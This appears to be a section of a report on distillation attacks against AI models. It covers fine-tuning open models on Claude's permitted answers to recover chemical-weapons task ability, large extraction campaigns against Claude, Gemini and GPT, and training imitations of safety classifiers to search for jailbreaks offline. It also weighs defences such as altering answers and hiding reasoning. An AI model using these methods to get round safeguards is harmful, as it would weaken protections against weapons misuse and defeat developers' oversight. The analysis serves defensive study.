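An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals without copying another model, so the more serious question is whether distillation can give the open model dangerous abilities it lacks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight tasks involving chemical weapons. It used four open models that no longer refused requests and fine-tuned them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless questions from a related field.

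They measured how much of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted Claude the training closed. If $m_W$ is the open model's original score, $m_F$ its score after fine-tuning and $m_S$ Claude's score, the share recovered is

$$\frac{m_F - m_W}{m_S - m_W}.$$

For example, scores of 2, 3.2 and 5 would mean the model had recovered 40% of the gap. The real figures ranged from about 25% for the smallest open model to 39% for the one that gained most.

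Unlike the medical study, this experiment tested whether fine-tuning on other text would give the same improvement. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of text from textbooks, or on the open model's own answers, produced little gain or made the model worse, so the improvement came from Claude's answers and not from fine-tuning itself. Answers with a similar length and format but about less closely related sciences helped much less, so the open model was learning more than Claude's style.

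Safeguards reduced the open model's gain from training on the answers but did not prevent it. The open model recovered 51% of the gap when trained on harmful answers and 34%, about a third less, when trained on permitted ones. The quality of the model giving the answers mattered more. Permitted answers from Claude Opus 4, a newer model, let the open model recover 71% of the same gap, more than the older model's harmful answers did.

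Even severe over-refusal by classifiers gave essentially no protection in a test by Kaunismaa and colleagues. The classifier system from Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions, but they found enough permitted answers elsewhere to recover 49% of the gap. Answers from a model without classifiers recovered about the same share (47%).

These percentages are scores on eight written tasks, and nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory, where one mistake can ruin a procedure. The AI judge that gave the scores agreed with chemical weapons experts in 88% of comparisons, but caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in good answers. The keyword-based grading that Anthropic had used to test its classifiers caught 10.5% of them, so those earlier tests may have counted some useless answers as successful jailbreaks.

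The results are a serious problem for any safeguard that judges one answer at a time. Such a safeguard may correctly judge that no single answer in the training set could help someone do harm, but a model can still learn something dangerous from thousands of them together. Glukhov and colleagues had argued that an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless parts and combine them afterwards, but here the attacker doesn't need to ask about the parts.

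Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that a company could respond by offering detailed answers on some subjects only to people whose identity it has checked. This would inconvenience many chemists and students. The researchers also recommend that developers of open models test before release how much a model would gain from this kind of training, and allow for the stronger models that will appear later.

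### Millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT and Gemini

Companies that sell access to models say large-scale distillation is already common. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mostly asked for help with programming, reasoning and tool use, which Claude also provides to ordinary customers.

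Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts rather than harmful content. The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, and other companies had noticed some of the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Account bans did not end the campaigns, because the companies bought access through resellers that replaced banned accounts with new ones. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

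Google's example was smaller and involved the model's written reasoning. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. The full reasoning is useful to someone training a copy because it contains the steps that led to the answer. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Google names no company and attributes such attempts to businesses and researchers around the world.

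OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). According to the memo, as quoted by The News, DeepSeek employees hid the source of their requests behind third-party services and wrote programs to collect answers. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

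In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a campaign by operators linked to Alibaba that extracted 28 million responses. By September, Anthropic was attributing 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The exchanges came from more than 3,500 accounts and averaged roughly 43,000 per account, compared with about 670 in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the seven labs also harvested other users' exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse ranging from fraud to weapons, most of which involved older models. The only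 case that involved Anthropic's newest and strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos, was distillation.

The US government supports the accusations. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither had been released by then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

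Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Anthropic describes its technical evidence without publishing the request logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since its February announcement uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. The number of exchanges is better established than their effect, because a company can collect millions of answers and gain little from them. There is also a dispute about how unusual the behaviour is. Distillation is a standard technique, and Fortune (2026) asks where industry standard practice begins.

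Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but the copying company can later train the copy to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most questions that were plainly malicious but never refused to develop working attacks as an agent. A model from a company accused of distillation can therefore have some safeguards, though CAISI's tests don't show whether distillation caused the gaps.

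### Learning where a safeguard draws the line

Attackers can copy a safeguard as well as an ability. Each time a system answers or blocks a request, it reveals whether the safeguard permits that request. Someone who collects enough of these decisions can train an imitation of the safeguard. Kaunismaa and colleagues mention earlier attacks on machine-learning systems in which attackers trained a model to mimic a closed system, searched the imitation for weaknesses, and used those weaknesses to attack the original.

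The imitation lets an attacker do most of the searching in private, where the company can't notice the attempts or ban the account. Suppose each jailbreak that works on the imitation has an independent probability $a$ of working on the original. The attacker would then need $1/a$ attempts on the real system on average, or five if $a$ is 0.2. By comparison, Anthropic's paid testers sent 198,000 queries to its final classifier system and found one serious vulnerability.

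Training the imitation also takes queries, which are riskier for the attacker than those used to copy abilities. A distiller can learn programming from Claude without triggering a block, but learning the boundary of a weapons classifier requires requests on both sides of it. The system will block many of these requests, and repeated blocks on one account are a warning sign. The imitation might also agree with the original on 99% of ordinary requests and still be wrong about most of the borderline ones, which are the ones an attacker cares about.

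If an output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user learns not only that it was blocked but also roughly which words caused the block. Debenedetti and colleagues used a similar signal from a filter against copying to reconstruct private keys one token at a time. A company could hide the stopping point by checking the whole answer before showing any of it, but users would wait longer.

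Jahan and Sun suggest varying refusals at random to make them harder to imitate, and hiding the probabilities the model assigns to words, but they test neither idea. Unpredictable refusals would also make the service worse for legitimate users, and security specialists already complain about inconsistent refusals.

### Answers made less useful for training

Since a distiller's questions look harmless, some companies try to make the answers less useful for training. Google says it has defences that can lower the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers, but doesn't say how they work or how often they affect other users. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers.

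The difficulty is that an answer that is good for a customer is usually good for training too. If a company makes the answers wrong, the distiller can check them and throw away the bad ones. Suppose the company alters a share $q$ of the answers and the distiller's checks catch a share $d$ of the altered ones. The share of altered answers left in the training data is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}.$$

If the company alters half of the answers and the distiller catches 90% of the changes, only about 9% of the remaining data is altered. The distiller also loses 45% of the answers it collected, which raises its costs. Checks are easiest for programming and mathematics, where a program can test the result. Programming was a main target of the campaigns against Claude. The agencies report that Chinese companies already use elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Changes that leave an answer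 correct but less useful for training would be harder to catch and to make.

Hiding a model's reasoning leaves its final answer unchanged. In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the defences restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and the figure refers to reasoning tokens extracted. Even a cut of that size would leave a lot of material. If it applied to a campaign of 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, compared with 13 million in MiniMax's entire campaign.

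*Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the reduction as a fall in suspected extraction, so it also covers only the extraction that Anthropic can measure. If distillers switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise, the figure would improve even though they collected no less. The defence protects the model's reasoning more than its abilities, since a distiller can still train a model on the final answers.

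These safeguards have drawbacks for ordinary users. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, which could still mean almost 10,000 in every ten million. Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even when the user gets no answer. Developers who want to know why their software agent made a mistake may also be unable to see its reasoning.

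A user who is blocked at least knows that something went wrong. If a company secretly alters its model's answers instead, a programmer it mistakes for a distiller might get slightly worse code and have no reason to check it. The same mistake would be more dangerous with medical advice. The company could limit the harm by altering only the model's written reasoning, or by requiring strong evidence from an account's whole history before changing any answers.
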